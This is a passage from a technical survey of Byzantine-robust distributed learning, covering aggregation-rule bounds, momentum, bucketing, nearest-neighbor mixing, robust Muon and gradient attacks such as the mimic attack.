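The table gives the smallest κ proved so far for each rule. The values for the medians and the trimmed mean come from Allouah and colleagues, and those for Krum and Multi-Krum from Bareilles and colleagues. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) derives the value for centered clipping. Multi-Krum here averages the n − b vectors with the best scores. The computational complexities leave out constants, d is the number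 of parameters, and ε is the accuracy to which the server computes the geometric median.

| Rule | Proved κ | n = 20, b = 4 | n = 20, b = 1 | Operations per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 5.83(n − b)/(n − 2b) | 7.8 | 6.2 | n²d |
| Multi-Krum | (√(n − 2b) + √(2b) + b/√(n − b))²/(n − 2b) | 4.4 | 1.9 | n²d |
| Coordinate-wise median | 4(n − b)²/(n − 2b)² | 7.1 | 4.5 | nd |
| Geometric median | 4(n − b)²/(n − 2b)² | 7.1 | 4.5 | nd + d/ε² |
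| Trimmed mean | 6b(n − b)/(n − 2b)² | 2.7 | 0.35 | nd log n |
| Centered clipping | 25.5(b/n)√(n − b) | 20.4 | 5.5 | nd |
| Limit for any rule | b/(n − 2b) | 0.33 | 0.056 | |

When few workers are Byzantine, the trimmed mean has a clear advantage over Krum and the two medians. Its κ shrinks in proportion to b/n, as does the lower limit for any rule, so it is optimal up to a constant as long as b/n stays below a fixed fraction less than one half. The proved values of κ for Krum and the two medians never fall below 4. Nearest-neighbor mixing, which averages similar vectors before aggregation, reduces κ for these three rules to order b/n as well.

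The table lists upper bounds, however, and a rule may be better than its bound. Allouah and colleagues described their values as tight, but Bareilles and colleagues prove that the constant for Krum can be lowered from 6 to 5.83. They also define κ\* as the smallest κ for which a given rule satisfies the inequality, and look for examples that bound it from below. For Krum with n = 20 and b = 4, suppose nine workers send 1 and eleven send 0. Krum returns 0, the value sent by the larger group. If four of the workers sending 0 are Byzantine, the honest average is 9/16 and the squared error is 9/7 ≈ 1.29 times the honest variance. Krum's κ\* for this n and b is therefore between 1.29 and 7.8.

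These gaps affect the ranking. With one Byzantine worker out of 20, the same construction shows that Krum's κ\* is at least 0.9, while the trimmed mean's is at most 0.35, so the trimmed mean is better in the worst case. With four, Krum's is at least 1.29 and the trimmed mean's is at most 2.7, so these bounds don't determine which is better. Multi-Krum's κ\* with four Byzantine workers is between 1.33 and 4.4. The upper bound must be loose for small b, because it gives 1 when b = 0, even though Multi-Krum then averages all the vectors and has no error. If b is much smaller than n, the proof also shows no improvement over Krum until Multi-Krum averages about 17% of the vectors.

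### Measuring spread in the worst direction

None of the values in the table depends on the dimension d, whereas the 2018 bounds for the coordinate-wise rules grew with it. The dimension still affects the error through the variance, which is summed over all coordinates. If honest vectors have a million coordinates, each with variance 1, their total variance is a million. With κ = 1/3, the definition then permits an error of length √333,333 ≈ 577, and the whole error may lie in a single direction in which honest vectors typically differ by about 1.

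A stricter version replaces the total variance with the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, which is the variance in the direction where the vectors differ most. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, use it in the form

‖A(g₁, …, gₙ) − ḡ_S‖² ≤ κ · λ_max(Σ_S),

where Σ_S is the covariance matrix of the vectors in S. The eigenvalues of Σ_S add up to the total variance, so the largest can't exceed it, and a rule that satisfies this version satisfies the original with the same κ.

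If the variance is spread evenly over d directions, the largest eigenvalue is 1/d of the total. In the example, this would reduce the permitted squared error by a factor of a million, but only with at least as many honest workers as parameters, because the covariance matrix of n − b vectors has at most n − b − 1 non-zero eigenvalues. With 16 honest workers, the largest eigenvalue is at least 1,000,000/15 ≈ 66,700, and the permitted error falls from 577 to no less than 149. A neural network has far more parameters than there are workers, so the number of honest workers limits the improvement.

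Another 2023 paper by Allouah and colleagues introduced a rule designed for this measure, smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging (SMEA). The server considers every possible set of n − b vectors, computes the largest eigenvalue of each set's covariance matrix, and averages the set for which it is smallest. On the seven numbers, SMEA picks the five honest values and returns their exact mean, 1.02. For the eigenvalue version, its κ is of order

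(b/(n − b)) · (1 + b/(n − 2b))²,

which is the best possible order if b stays below a fixed fraction under one half. But searching all the sets is practical only for small groups. With 20 workers and b = 4 there are 4,845 sets, and with 100 workers and b = 20 there are about 5 × 10²⁰.

### The noise floor and how momentum removes it

Suppose that all honest workers draw on the same data and send their raw gradients. The honest vectors then differ only through gradient noise, so their expected variance is at most σ², and a κ-robust rule adds an expected squared error of at most κσ². The calculation from the one-step inequality carries over. For small step sizes, the bound that Ruan and colleagues prove on the average squared gradient norm approaches

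2(F(x₀) − F\*)/(γT) + 4γLσ²/(n − b) + κσ².

With a step size proportional to 1/√T, the first two terms go to zero as T grows, and κσ² remains as an error floor. For the trimmed mean with n = 20, b = 4 and σ² = 1, the proved floor is 2.7. A single honest worker running ordinary SGD with the same step sizes would have no floor.

Worker momentum removes this floor as it did in the 2021 proof, by reducing the variance multiplied by κ to less than ασ², where α is again the weight of the newest gradient. Old gradients are out of date by the same amount at every honest worker, so with identical data they shift the honest average but do not add to the spread. Ruan and colleagues set α = 32Lγ, which turns the floor into a term of at most 32Lγκσ² that vanishes along with the step size.

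For identical data, Allouah and colleagues had already proved this in 2023, and Ruan and colleagues extended it to workers whose data differ in a more general way. The older bound is more informative about noise. Its leading term is proportional to

σ√((6κ + 1/(n − b))/T),

whereas the 2026 bound has 1 + κ in place of 6κ + 1/(n − b) and so doesn't show the benefit of averaging over many workers.

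The number of steps needed for a given accuracy is proportional to 6κ + 1/(n − b), which equals 1 for one honest worker training alone. For 100 workers using the trimmed mean, it is 0.78 if two are Byzantine and 1.20 if three are, so the theorem guarantees faster training than with one honest worker only if at most 2% of the workers are Byzantine. The 2021 theorem for centered clipping is far weaker, because its constant of 4,000 rules out such a guarantee even with one Byzantine worker in 100. Real training may be much faster than either bound, because both assume that the rule makes its worst possible error at every step.

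### What the matching lower bound proves

Ruan and colleagues also prove that the floor of order κσ² is unavoidable in general without momentum. For any κ, training with some κ-robust rule on some smooth loss ends at a squared gradient norm of at least order κσ². Their proof constructs a rule whose error is always close to the permitted maximum and in the same direction. As in the earlier example of a constant shift, an error of −√κ·σ at every step makes training stop where the squared gradient is κσ².

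A smaller floor therefore can't be proved from κ-robustness alone. The median and Krum may still have lower floors, since neither was built to err in a fixed direction. In the earlier example of workers that send +1 or −1 at random, the median's errors cancel over time and leave no floor. With the skewed noise, of variance 0.75, the median's floor was about 0.058. The formula in the table gives κ = 4 for b = 0, so the general bound is 4 × 0.75 = 3, about 50 times the actual floor.

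The 2021 lower bound of order δσ² applies to every method that ignores which worker sent which gradient, including the trimmed mean without momentum. The trimmed mean's κ is also of order δ, so its error floor of order κσ² matches the lower bound up to a constant factor. For Krum and the medians, κσ² is larger than δσ² when δ is small, and only an analysis of each rule could close that gap.

### How many gradients training needs

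A convergence rate shows how fast one algorithm is, while a query lower bound applies to a whole class of algorithms. Shi and colleagues count one query each time every honest worker computes one stochastic gradient. They consider methods in which workers send combinations of their past gradients and the server applies a κ-robust rule. For nonconvex losses and workers with identical data, they prove that bringing the expected gradient norm down to ε takes at least on the order of

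LΔκσ²/ε⁴ + LΔσ²/((n − b)ε⁴) + LΔ/ε²

queries, where Δ = F(x₀) − F\*. The term LΔ/ε² is the cost of gradient descent without noise. The term with n − b is the usual cost of noise when n − b workers share the work, and the term with κ is the additional cost of not knowing which workers are honest. With L = Δ = σ = 1, ε = 0.1, κ = 1/3 and 16 honest workers, the three terms are about 3,330, 625 and 100, so the robustness term dominates.

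A one-parameter example shows where the κ term comes from. Suppose the gradient at the starting point is 2ε and each worker averages m stochastic gradients before sending, so the honest messages have variance σ²/m. As long as (2ε)² is less than κσ²/m, a κ-robust rule may return 0, and the model doesn't move. Preventing this takes about κσ²/(4ε²) gradients from each worker, which is 833 for κ = 1/3, σ = 1 and ε = 0.01. Adding workers doesn't help, because the variance between messages stays the same.

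For nonconvex losses, Shi and colleagues use a function with a chain of about 1/ε² coordinates that an algorithm can discover only one at a time. The stochastic gradients reveal the next coordinate so rarely that a permitted aggregation rule can keep the algorithm from discovering it for about κσ²/ε² queries. Multiplying the two numbers gives the 1/ε⁴ in the bound.

Here too, the proof uses the worst rule the definition allows. In 2018, Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li proved a lower bound for strongly convex losses that holds even for the best rule and has δ² where Shi and colleagues have κ. SafeguardSGD achieves a rate with δ² on nonconvex losses. This is consistent with the bound by Shi and colleagues because SafeguardSGD excludes workers based on their records instead of applying a κ-robust rule to each round's messages, and because its proof assumes a limit on the size of the noise.

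Momentum methods come close to the new lower bound, but their query counts have extra terms. Shi and colleagues propose a nested-loop method to remove them. The outer loop replaces the nonconvex loss with F(z) + L‖z − x‖², where x is the current model. The added term makes this function strongly convex, so it has a single minimum, which the inner loops approximate. The inner loops use Nesterov's acceleration, in which each step starts from a point slightly further along the direction of the last move, and they restart several times, doubling the mini-batch size each time. The outer loop then moves x to the result and repeats. About 32LΔ/ε² outer iterations are enough, and the total number of queries matches the lower bound except for a logarithmic factor on the noise-free term.

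Nobody has shown that the full method works on a neural network. Shi and colleagues left it out of their experiments because it has too many settings to tune. They tested only the accelerated inner method, on MNIST with each worker holding a few classes of digits. In logistic regression with two Byzantine workers out of ten, its worst result across nine attacks was better than that of robust SGD, both with and without momentum, for most of the 14 aggregation rules. On a small convolutional network, it was best in most cases, but robust SGD with momentum was close.

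### The price of robustness when nobody attacks

A server usually doesn't know whether any worker is Byzantine, so it may run a robust rule for months without an attack. Yang, Shi and Li (2025), in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*, analysed what this costs. They compare the rule's output with the average of all n vectors, since every worker is now honest, and again divide the squared error by the variance. For any rule that is κ-robust against b Byzantine workers, the worst-case ratio is at least

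b/(n − b).

The example with zeros and ones also explains this. When n − b workers send 0 and b send 1, a κ-robust rule must return 0. If all n workers are honest, the correct average is b/n and the variance is b(n − b)/n², so the squared error, b²/n², is b/(n − b) times the variance. The b workers that sent 1 might be the only ones whose mini-batches contained a rare class, as in the unbalanced MNIST test.

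For 20 workers, the ratio is at least 0.05 if the server prepares for one Byzantine worker, 0.25 for four and 0.67 for eight. An operator who sets b high for safety therefore accepts a larger worst-case error, even if no attack occurs. Yang and colleagues prove that this lower bound is tight and find a similar trade-off in the convergence rate. Ruan and colleagues state that their convergence bounds hold without attackers if the no-attack ratio replaces κ. Momentum therefore removes the part of this error that comes from gradient noise, at least when the workers have identical data.

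### Robust aggregation for the Muon optimizer

All these results assume that the server subtracts a multiple of the aggregate from the model. Muon, an optimizer that has done well on large language models, changes the aggregate first. It treats the update for each weight matrix as a matrix and sets all its singular values to 1, so that the update has equal strength in every direction it contains. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* combines this with robust aggregation:

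1. Each honest worker updates its running average of gradients and sends it.
2. The server applies a robust rule to the n averages.
3. The server orthogonalizes the result, which means setting the singular values to 1. In practice it approximates this with five steps of a procedure called Newton–Schulz iteration.
4. The server moves the model by a fixed distance γ in the opposite direction.

Byzantine workers can change the direction of the step but not its length.

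The analysis measures gradients by the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, and assumes that the rule's expected error is at most a times the average distance between two honest messages. For workers with identical data and exact orthogonalization, the average gradient norm over T steps is at most

(F(x₀) − F\*)/(γT) + 2Lγ/α + 2νσ(1/√(n − b) + √2·a)(√α + 1/(αT)),

where ν converts ordinary lengths to nuclear norms and is about 23 for a 512 × 512 matrix. If γ shrinks like T^(−3/4) and α like T^(−1/2), the whole bound goes to zero at the rate T^(−1/4). For the squared norm this is the familiar 1/√T.

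The factor a has the same role as κ, but it never falls below 1/2, however few workers are Byzantine. In the example with zeros and ones, the error is b/(n − b), and the average distance between honest messages is about twice that when b is small, so their ratio stays near 1/2 as b falls. κ can become small because it uses squared distances, and the squared error shrinks like b² while the variance shrinks like b. The bound for Muon therefore does not show that one attacker among 100 workers does less harm than ten.

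The main experiment trained ResNet-18, an image network with 11 million parameters, on CIFAR-10. Five of the 25 workers were Byzantine, and the honest workers held very different mixtures of classes. The server averaged random pairs of messages and took an approximate geometric median of the results. Muon reached 88.0% accuracy without an attack and 74.0% under the most damaging attack, which shifted every coordinate against the sign of the honest average. Under that attack, the next best method used only the signs of the aggregate and reached 41.3%.

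Most of Muon's lead probably comes from faster training rather than greater robustness. In a test to separate the two, Muon and a version that only rescales each layer's update ran for 200 rounds from the same trained models. Without an attack, they reached 91.4% and 90.8% accuracy. When the attackers reversed the honest average and sent it at five times its length, accuracy was 85.0% with Muon and 82.4% with rescaling. Under a strong directional attack, it was 83.7% and 82.3%, and the difference in how much the attack reduced accuracy was within the range of chance.

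The choice of aggregation rule made little difference until the attacks became strong. Under the mild attacks, plain averaging did at least as well as the geometric median in every comparison. If five of 25 workers send the reversed honest average, the overall average is still 0.6 times the honest one, and Muon's update doesn't depend on the average's length. In the harder test, the attackers query the geometric median before choosing a message. Accuracy fell from 88.7% to 10.0% (chance) with plain averaging and from 88.1% to 36.5% with the geometric median.

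Averaging gradients over more rounds by lowering α did not always improve accuracy, although it shrinks the noise term in the bound. Under the directional attack, accuracy was 73.4% without momentum (α = 1), 82.7% with α = 0.3, 74.0% with α = 0.1 and 51.0% with α = 0.03. Lowering α also increases the term 2Lγ/α, which accounts for out-of-date gradients, and the runs lasted only 500 rounds.

The paper also reports results for a language model with 38 million parameters, trained on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, with seven honest and two Byzantine workers. With Muon, the model's perplexity per byte (lower is better, and 1 is perfect) rose from 1.875 without an attack to 1.938 under the strong directional attack. With AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models, it rose from 2.268 to 2.358.

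## Workers with different data, 2020–2026

Worker momentum removes the error floor caused by gradient noise because noise averages out over many rounds, but differences between workers' data don't. If one phone holds messages in Finnish and all the others hold messages in English, its gradients differ from theirs in much the same way every round, as a malicious worker's would in a time-coupled attack. The server can't tell whether such a worker is honest or malicious. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, point out that the server should ignore the worker if it is malicious but needs its gradients if it is honest, since no other worker has those data.

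### Two cases with identical messages

Suppose 20 workers train a model with one parameter, x, and compute exact gradients, so there is no noise. Sixteen workers send x, the gradient of x²/2. The other four send x − a, the gradient of (x − a)²/2. The server knows that four workers are Byzantine, but there are at least two possibilities:

- The four unusual workers are Byzantine. The honest loss is x²/2, which has its minimum at 0.
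- The four unusual workers are honest, and four of the other 16 are Byzantine workers imitating the majority. Of the 16 honest workers, 12 send x and four send x − a. Their average gradient is x − a/4, so the honest loss has its minimum at a/4.

The server receives the same messages in both cases, so it ends at the same point, x̂. The squared gradient there is x̂² in the first case and (x̂ − a/4)² in the second. The larger of these is smallest at x̂ = a/8, where both equal a²/64. Keeping a record of each worker's messages doesn't help, because the records are also identical.

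The damage depends on a, which measures how unusual an honest worker's data can be. In the second case, the honest gradients have a variance of 3a²/16. If this variance is at most G², then a² can be as large as 16G²/3, and at that value the squared gradient is at least G²/12 in one of the two cases. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that for every algorithm, including randomized ones, there is a problem on which the squared gradient stays at least of order δG², however many gradients the workers compute.

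### Why the definition needs B

Bounding the variance of the honest workers' gradients by G² at every x is a strong assumption. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, show that it can fail even in least-squares regression with two honest workers. One worker has a single example that gives the loss x²/2. The other has an example whose input is zero, so its loss is 1/2 for every x. Their gradients are x and 0, so the average is x/2 and the variance is x²/4, which grows without limit as x moves away from 0.

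The more general condition, (G, B)-heterogeneity, lets the variance grow with the gradient:

(1/(n − b)) · Σ ‖∇fᵢ(x) − ∇F(x)‖² ≤ G² + B²‖∇F(x)‖², summed over honest i.

In the regression example, ‖∇F(x)‖² is also x²/4, so the condition holds with G = 0 and B = 1. At a stationary point of F, the last term is zero, so G² limits how much the honest gradients can differ there. B allows for differences in scale, such as when one worker's loss is much steeper than another's.

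B can be large. For convex honest losses, Allouah and colleagues prove that the condition holds with B² = 2L_max/μ − 1, where L_max is the largest smoothness constant among the honest losses and μ is the curvature of F in its flattest direction. If L_max/μ is 10, this gives B² = 19, though a smaller value may also work.

### A breakdown point below one half

Under this condition, no algorithm can guarantee a squared gradient norm smaller than

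(1/4) · bG²/(n − (2 + B²)b),

as Allouah and colleagues prove. For 20 workers, four of them Byzantine, the fraction b/(n − (2 + B²)b) is 1/3 when B² = 0, which gives the G²/12 of the first example. It is 1/2 when B² = 1 and becomes infinite when B² = 3. In general, no guarantee is possible once the Byzantine fraction reaches the breakdown point,

1/(2 + B²).

This is one half only if B = 0. With B² = 19, it is about 5%.

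A change to the first example shows how 20% of the workers can be enough. Twelve of the 20 workers have flat losses, so they always send 0. Four others send x, and the last four send x − a. One of these groups of four is Byzantine, but the server receives the same messages whichever it is. In either case, 12 of the 16 honest workers send 0 and four send some value g. The average is g/4 and the variance is 3g²/16, which is three times the square of the average. The condition therefore holds with B² = 3 and G = 0, however large a is. The honest workers' average loss has its minimum at 0 in one case and at a in the other, and at any x̂ its squared gradient is at least a²/64 in one of the two cases.

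Although 80% of the workers are honest, the gradients of the 12 with flat losses contain no information about where the minimum is. The server must therefore choose between four honest workers and four attackers, as it would if half of all workers were Byzantine. The proof by Allouah and colleagues uses nearly flat losses for the same purpose.

They also tested for this effect experimentally. Ten honest workers, each holding images of a single digit, trained a logistic regression on MNIST alongside one to nine Byzantine workers that sent reversed gradients. With each of four robust rules, training failed as soon as the Byzantine fraction exceeded one quarter. One quarter would be the breakdown point if B² were 2, but the rules may have failed before reaching the theoretical limit because their κ is larger than the minimum possible.

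### The floor from heterogeneity

The one-step inequality also gives an upper bound. A κ-robust rule has a squared error of at most κ times the variance of the honest vectors. If the workers send exact gradients and the step size is 1/L, summing the inequality over T steps gives

avg ‖∇F‖² ≤ 2L(F(x₀) − F\*)/T + κG² + κB² · avg ‖∇F‖²,

where avg is the average over all steps. Moving the last term to the left and dividing by 1 − κB² gives

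avg ‖∇F‖² ≤ [2L(F(x₀) − F\*)/T + κG²]/(1 − κB²).

This requires κB² < 1. The floor κG²/(1 − κB²) remains as T grows. With the smallest possible κ, b/(n − 2b), the floor is four times the lower bound and the breakdown point is the same. The factor 1 − κB² also increases the bound on the number of steps, and Allouah and colleagues leave open whether this slowdown is unavoidable.

The floor for practical rules is much higher. For the trimmed mean with 20 workers, four of them Byzantine, the proved κ is 2.7, which gives a floor of 2.7G² when B = 0. There is no guarantee once B² exceeds 0.375. If the honest losses are quadratics that differ only in where their minima lie, an honest worker training alone ends at a squared gradient of G² on average, so the theorem's guarantee is weaker than what training alone would achieve.

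Ruan and colleagues extend this bound to mini-batches. Without momentum, the floor is of order (κσ² + κG²)/(1 − κB²). With worker momentum and shrinking steps, the σ² term disappears, leaving κG²/(1 − κB²). This term remains because, as α shrinks, each honest worker's message approaches its own true gradient, ∇fᵢ(x), and these gradients differ between workers. The first example has no noise for momentum to remove.

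They also prove a matching lower bound. For any κ, G and B with κB² < 1, there is a smooth loss and a κ-robust rule for which training ends at a squared gradient of this order, with or without momentum. They construct the rule for the proof, as in their lower bound for noise, so a particular rule may do better, though no rule can do better than the bound by Allouah and colleagues.

### The mimic attack

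Differences between workers' data can cause failures even without an attacker. Karimireddy and colleagues made the most common digit in MNIST about 500 times as frequent as the rarest, then sorted the data by digit and divided it among honest workers. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, but the coordinate-wise median reached only 80.4% because its model had learned only the most common digits. Larger batches would have made the honest gradients more alike in the earlier experiment with one example per worker, but they don't help here because each worker's batches still contain only the digits it has.

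The mimic attack creates such an imbalance even when each digit is equally common. Every Byzantine worker copies the same honest worker's message. If five of 25 workers do this, the copied worker's data have a weight of 6/25 in a plain average instead of 1/20. A filter can't separate the copies from the original, since an honest worker also sent that vector.

The attackers observe the honest workers' vectors for about one pass through the data and estimate the direction in which these vectors vary most. They then copy the worker whose vectors lie furthest out in that direction.

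### Bucketing

Karimireddy and colleagues respond by averaging small random groups of vectors before applying a robust rule. In each round the server:

1. shuffles the n vectors;
2. divides them into buckets of s vectors each;
3. averages the vectors in each bucket;
4. applies Krum, a median or another rule to the n/s averages.

The expected squared distance between averages of s honest vectors is s times smaller than between single honest vectors. Averaging adds negligible computation and leaves the aggregation rule fewer vectors to process. Shuffling also stops Krum from repeatedly choosing the same worker.

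In theory, s should be as large as the rule can tolerate, which is about δ_max/δ for a rule that can handle a fraction δ_max of bad vectors. This choice reduces the squared error of Krum and the geometric median from order ρ² to order δρ², where ρ² is the expected squared distance between honest vectors. With worker momentum, the resulting bound on the squared gradient has a floor of order δG², which matches the lower bound up to a constant.

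The table shows test accuracy on MNIST with unequal data and s = 2. In the mimic test, five of 25 workers were Byzantine. Those runs were much shorter, so even plain averaging reached only 92.7%.

| Rule | Unbalanced digits, no attack | With bucketing | Mimic attack | With bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
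| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centered clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

Bucketing helped Krum and both medians in both tests. Centered clipping did nearly as well without it. Plain averaging did best against the mimic attack, in which Byzantine workers copy an honest worker's vector, because the copies can only change that vector's weight in the average. They do more damage with Krum, which selects one vector from a dense group.

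### Does bucketing help the attackers?

A single Byzantine vector can spoil the average of its whole bucket. Karimireddy and colleagues acknowledge that bucketing may therefore multiply the Byzantine fraction by up to the bucket size s, so they limit s. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, calculate that with s = 2, a rule that tolerates just under half of its inputs being bad may tolerate only a quarter of workers being Byzantine. In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah and colleagues object that the random shuffle weakens robustness in the worst case and adds randomness even when workers send exact gradients.

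The disagreement over bucketing is about how much the worst case, in which every Byzantine worker lands in a different bucket, matters. This case is not rare. When 20 workers are shuffled into ten buckets of two and five of them are Byzantine, it happens in 52% of shuffles and makes half of the bucket averages bad. With eight Byzantine workers, 6.5 of the ten buckets are bad on average, although 60% of the workers are honest. Bucketing is therefore a reasonable choice when the Byzantine fraction is well below 1/(2s), where s is the bucket size, but a poor one near or above that limit.

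### Nearest-neighbor mixing

In nearest-neighbor mixing, the server replaces each vector with the average of the n − b vectors closest to it, including itself, and then applies a robust rule to the n averages. The method does not use random groups. Finding the neighbors takes on the order of n²d operations, about as many as Krum.

In the earlier example, five honest workers sent 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, and two attackers sent 100. The five values nearest each honest value are the honest ones, so mixing replaces all five with their mean, 1.02. Each 100 becomes 40.7. The median of the results is 1.02, compared with 1.1 without mixing. But mixing doesn't always help. If the attackers copy the worker that sent 1.4, the median is 1.1 without mixing and 1.16 with it.

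Allouah and colleagues prove that mixing turns a κ-robust rule into one whose coefficient is at most

8b/(n − b) · (κ + 1).

This holds for every set of vectors, not just on average over random shuffles. Its order, b/n, is the best possible if the original κ is bounded and b/n stays below a fixed constant less than one half.

Because of the constant 8, the proof shows an improvement only when the Byzantine fraction is small. Wang and colleagues note that the fraction must be below κ/(8 + 9κ), which is always less than 1/9. With 20 workers, the coefficient for the median falls from 4.5 to 2.3 if one is Byzantine, but rises from 7.1 to 16.2 if four are.

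In practice, mixing worked with much higher fractions of Byzantine workers. Allouah and colleagues used worker momentum to train a convolutional network on MNIST with 17 workers, four of them Byzantine (24%). They assigned the images using a Dirichlet distribution with a concentration parameter of 0.1, which gives each worker its own random mixture of classes. Smaller values of the parameter make the mixtures more unequal. The table shows the lowest accuracy over five attacks. Without Byzantine workers, plain averaging reached 98.0%.

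| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbor mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

These are the highest accuracies reached during each run, so they don't show whether accuracy fell later. With bucketing, the median and the trimmed mean have the same result because 17 workers fill nine buckets, and trimming four values from each end leaves only the median.

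Other methods were more accurate than mixing against some attacks. Under an optimized version of *A Little Is Enough*, the geometric median alone reached 92.0%, while mixing reached 81.3% and bucketing 39.8%. Against reversed gradients, bucketing reached 91.3% and mixing 86.3%. The advantage of mixing is that no attack in the test reduced its accuracy below 70%.

The trimmed mean gained about 52 points from mixing, although its κ already had the best possible order without mixing. Allouah and colleagues suggest that an average-case analysis might explain the gain. On CIFAR-10 with two Byzantine workers out of 17, mixing was also far better than bucketing against the *A Little Is Enough* attack, but the gap was smaller under the other attacks.

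### Separating noise from unequal data

Ruan and colleagues tested whether momentum reduces only the error from noise. They trained a small network on MNIST with 17 workers, using Krum, the two medians and the trimmed mean. For comparison, they trained with momentum and a plain average of the honest workers.

Two experiments without attackers tested the robust rules with and without worker momentum. The first used batches of 64, which have little noise, and very unequal data (a concentration of 0.1). Momentum made little difference, and the robust rules did worse than plain averaging either way. The second used a batch size of 1 and nearly equal data (a concentration of 10). The robust rules did much worse than plain averaging without momentum but came close to it with momentum. This agrees with the theory, in which momentum removes the term for gradient noise (σ²) and leaves the term for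 differences between workers' data (G²).

Four Byzantine workers took part only in tests that combined a batch size of 1 with very unequal data. Momentum helped under label flipping, reversed gradients and *A Little Is Enough*, but the results never matched those of plain averaging. The results were similar for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with batches of four and a concentration of 0.5. Since these runs changed noise and heterogeneity together, they don't show how much each contributes under attack.

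### Momentum on the workers or on the server

The server can apply momentum instead of the workers. Workers then send ordinary gradients, and the server combines them with a robust rule and keeps a running average of the results. Workers don't have to store anything between rounds, which suits phones that participate only occasionally.

*A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* compares worker momentum with server momentum, mostly using Krum as the aggregation rule. On CIFAR-10 with equal data, worker momentum withstood attacks better than ordinary server momentum. Unequal data (a concentration of 0.5) hurt the worker-momentum methods most, and server momentum generally did better. Under reversed gradients, one server method beat its worker counterpart by 5.9 points with 20% Byzantine workers and by 6.7 points with 30%. On MNIST, worker momentum did badly under the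 mimic attack, but one version of it beat the proposed server method under reversed gradients.

The paper's explanation is that running averages drift apart when workers have different data. Krum may make this worse by repeatedly selecting the same few workers, because running averages change slowly. When Krum is applied to noisy gradients instead, it selects different workers in different rounds, so more of the data influence the model.

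This doesn't contradict Ruan and colleagues, who compared worker momentum with no momentum and saw its clearest benefits with batches of one to four examples. The CIFAR-10 comparison used batches of 32, which leave less noise for worker momentum to remove. But server momentum ignores which worker sent which vector, so the 2021 lower bound of order δσ² applies to it. Server momentum is therefore a better candidate when batches are large and workers have different data, and worker momentum when noise is the main problem.

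### What can lower the floor

If G = 0, every honest worker's gradient is zero wherever ∇F is zero. This can happen in an overparameterized model, which has enough parameters to fit all the honest data at once. Honest gradients then become more alike as training nears its end, so attackers can deviate less from them without being noticed. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that the floor disappears if B² < 1/(60cδ), where c is the constant in the aggregation rule's error limit cδρ². Even with c = 1 and 10% Byzantine workers, B² must be below 1/6. In their MNIST tests, the measured B² fell as they made the network wider. If B is large, no guarantee is possible even when G = 0, as the example with 12 flat losses shows.

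Part of B can come from small samples rather than from real differences between workers. *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) studies regression in which all workers' inputs have the same covariance and each worker draws new examples every round. For linear regression with batches of m examples, B² shrinks in proportion to 1/m, so requiring a large enough batch replaces the condition κB² < 1. The remaining floor is κ times the average squared difference between the workers' true models. Assuming equal covariance excludes cases like the flat losses, where more data would not make the workers' curvatures equal.

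**Shared data.** An operator that owns the training data can shuffle them before distributing them. If each worker receives k random examples, the workers' data differ only by sampling error, and G² falls in proportion to 1/k. Karimireddy and colleagues cite public-cloud training and volunteer computing as settings where this is possible. In federated learning it usually isn't, because the data must stay with their owners.

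A server with a few trusted examples could tell the two cases apart, but only if those examples include the unusual data. For example, trusted messages in English would not show whether the phone with Finnish messages is honest. Ruan and colleagues leave such methods out of their analysis because clean data are often unavailable.

Centered clipping with a fixed radius τ lets attackers shift the result by up to δτ, even when all honest gradients have become equal. For the method to benefit from an overparameterized model, the radius has to shrink along with the differences between honest vectors. Karimireddy and colleagues left designing such an adaptive clipping rule as an open problem in their bucketing paper.

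Even a well-chosen radius leaves a bias if the workers' data differ. Wang and colleagues show that the bias from distant outliers grows with the heterogeneity and the Byzantine fraction. They propose ignoring any vector beyond the radius instead of shortening it, and estimating the radius from the received vectors. On the seven numbers with τ = 0.5, repeated clipping settles at about 1.23, while their rule starting from 1 settles at 1.02, the honest mean. But their rule also discards honest workers' vectors beyond the radius, and it can't distinguish the two cases in the first example either.

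**Personalized models.** The lower bounds apply to a single model shared by all honest workers. A worker with its own model can use its own data as a trusted reference and learn from others only where they help. Suppose again that the honest losses are quadratics that differ only in where their minima lie, and that one example's gradient has a variance of 1. A worker that trains alone on 100 examples ends with a squared gradient of about 0.01 on its true loss. With the shared model, its squared gradient averages about G² without attackers, and (1 + κ)G² if the aggregation error reaches its lower bound. Ignoring the smaller sampling error of the pooled data, the shared model is better if G² is below 0.01 without attackers, or below 0.0075 with attackers and κ = 1/3.

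## Local steps, compressed messages and late workers, 2018–2026

The guarantees so far assume that every worker sends a full gradient in every round and that the server waits for all of them. For a model with a billion parameters, one gradient is about 4 gigabytes and takes over five minutes to send on a 100-megabit connection. Practical systems therefore communicate less often, send less each time, or stop waiting for slow workers, and each of these changes gives attackers new opportunities.

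### Local steps

In federated averaging, the usual algorithm for training on phones, the server sends the model x to a random sample of workers. Each takes H steps of SGD on its own data and sends back the total change in x, so one message covers H gradients. The robust version replaces the server's average of these changes with a trimmed mean or another robust rule.

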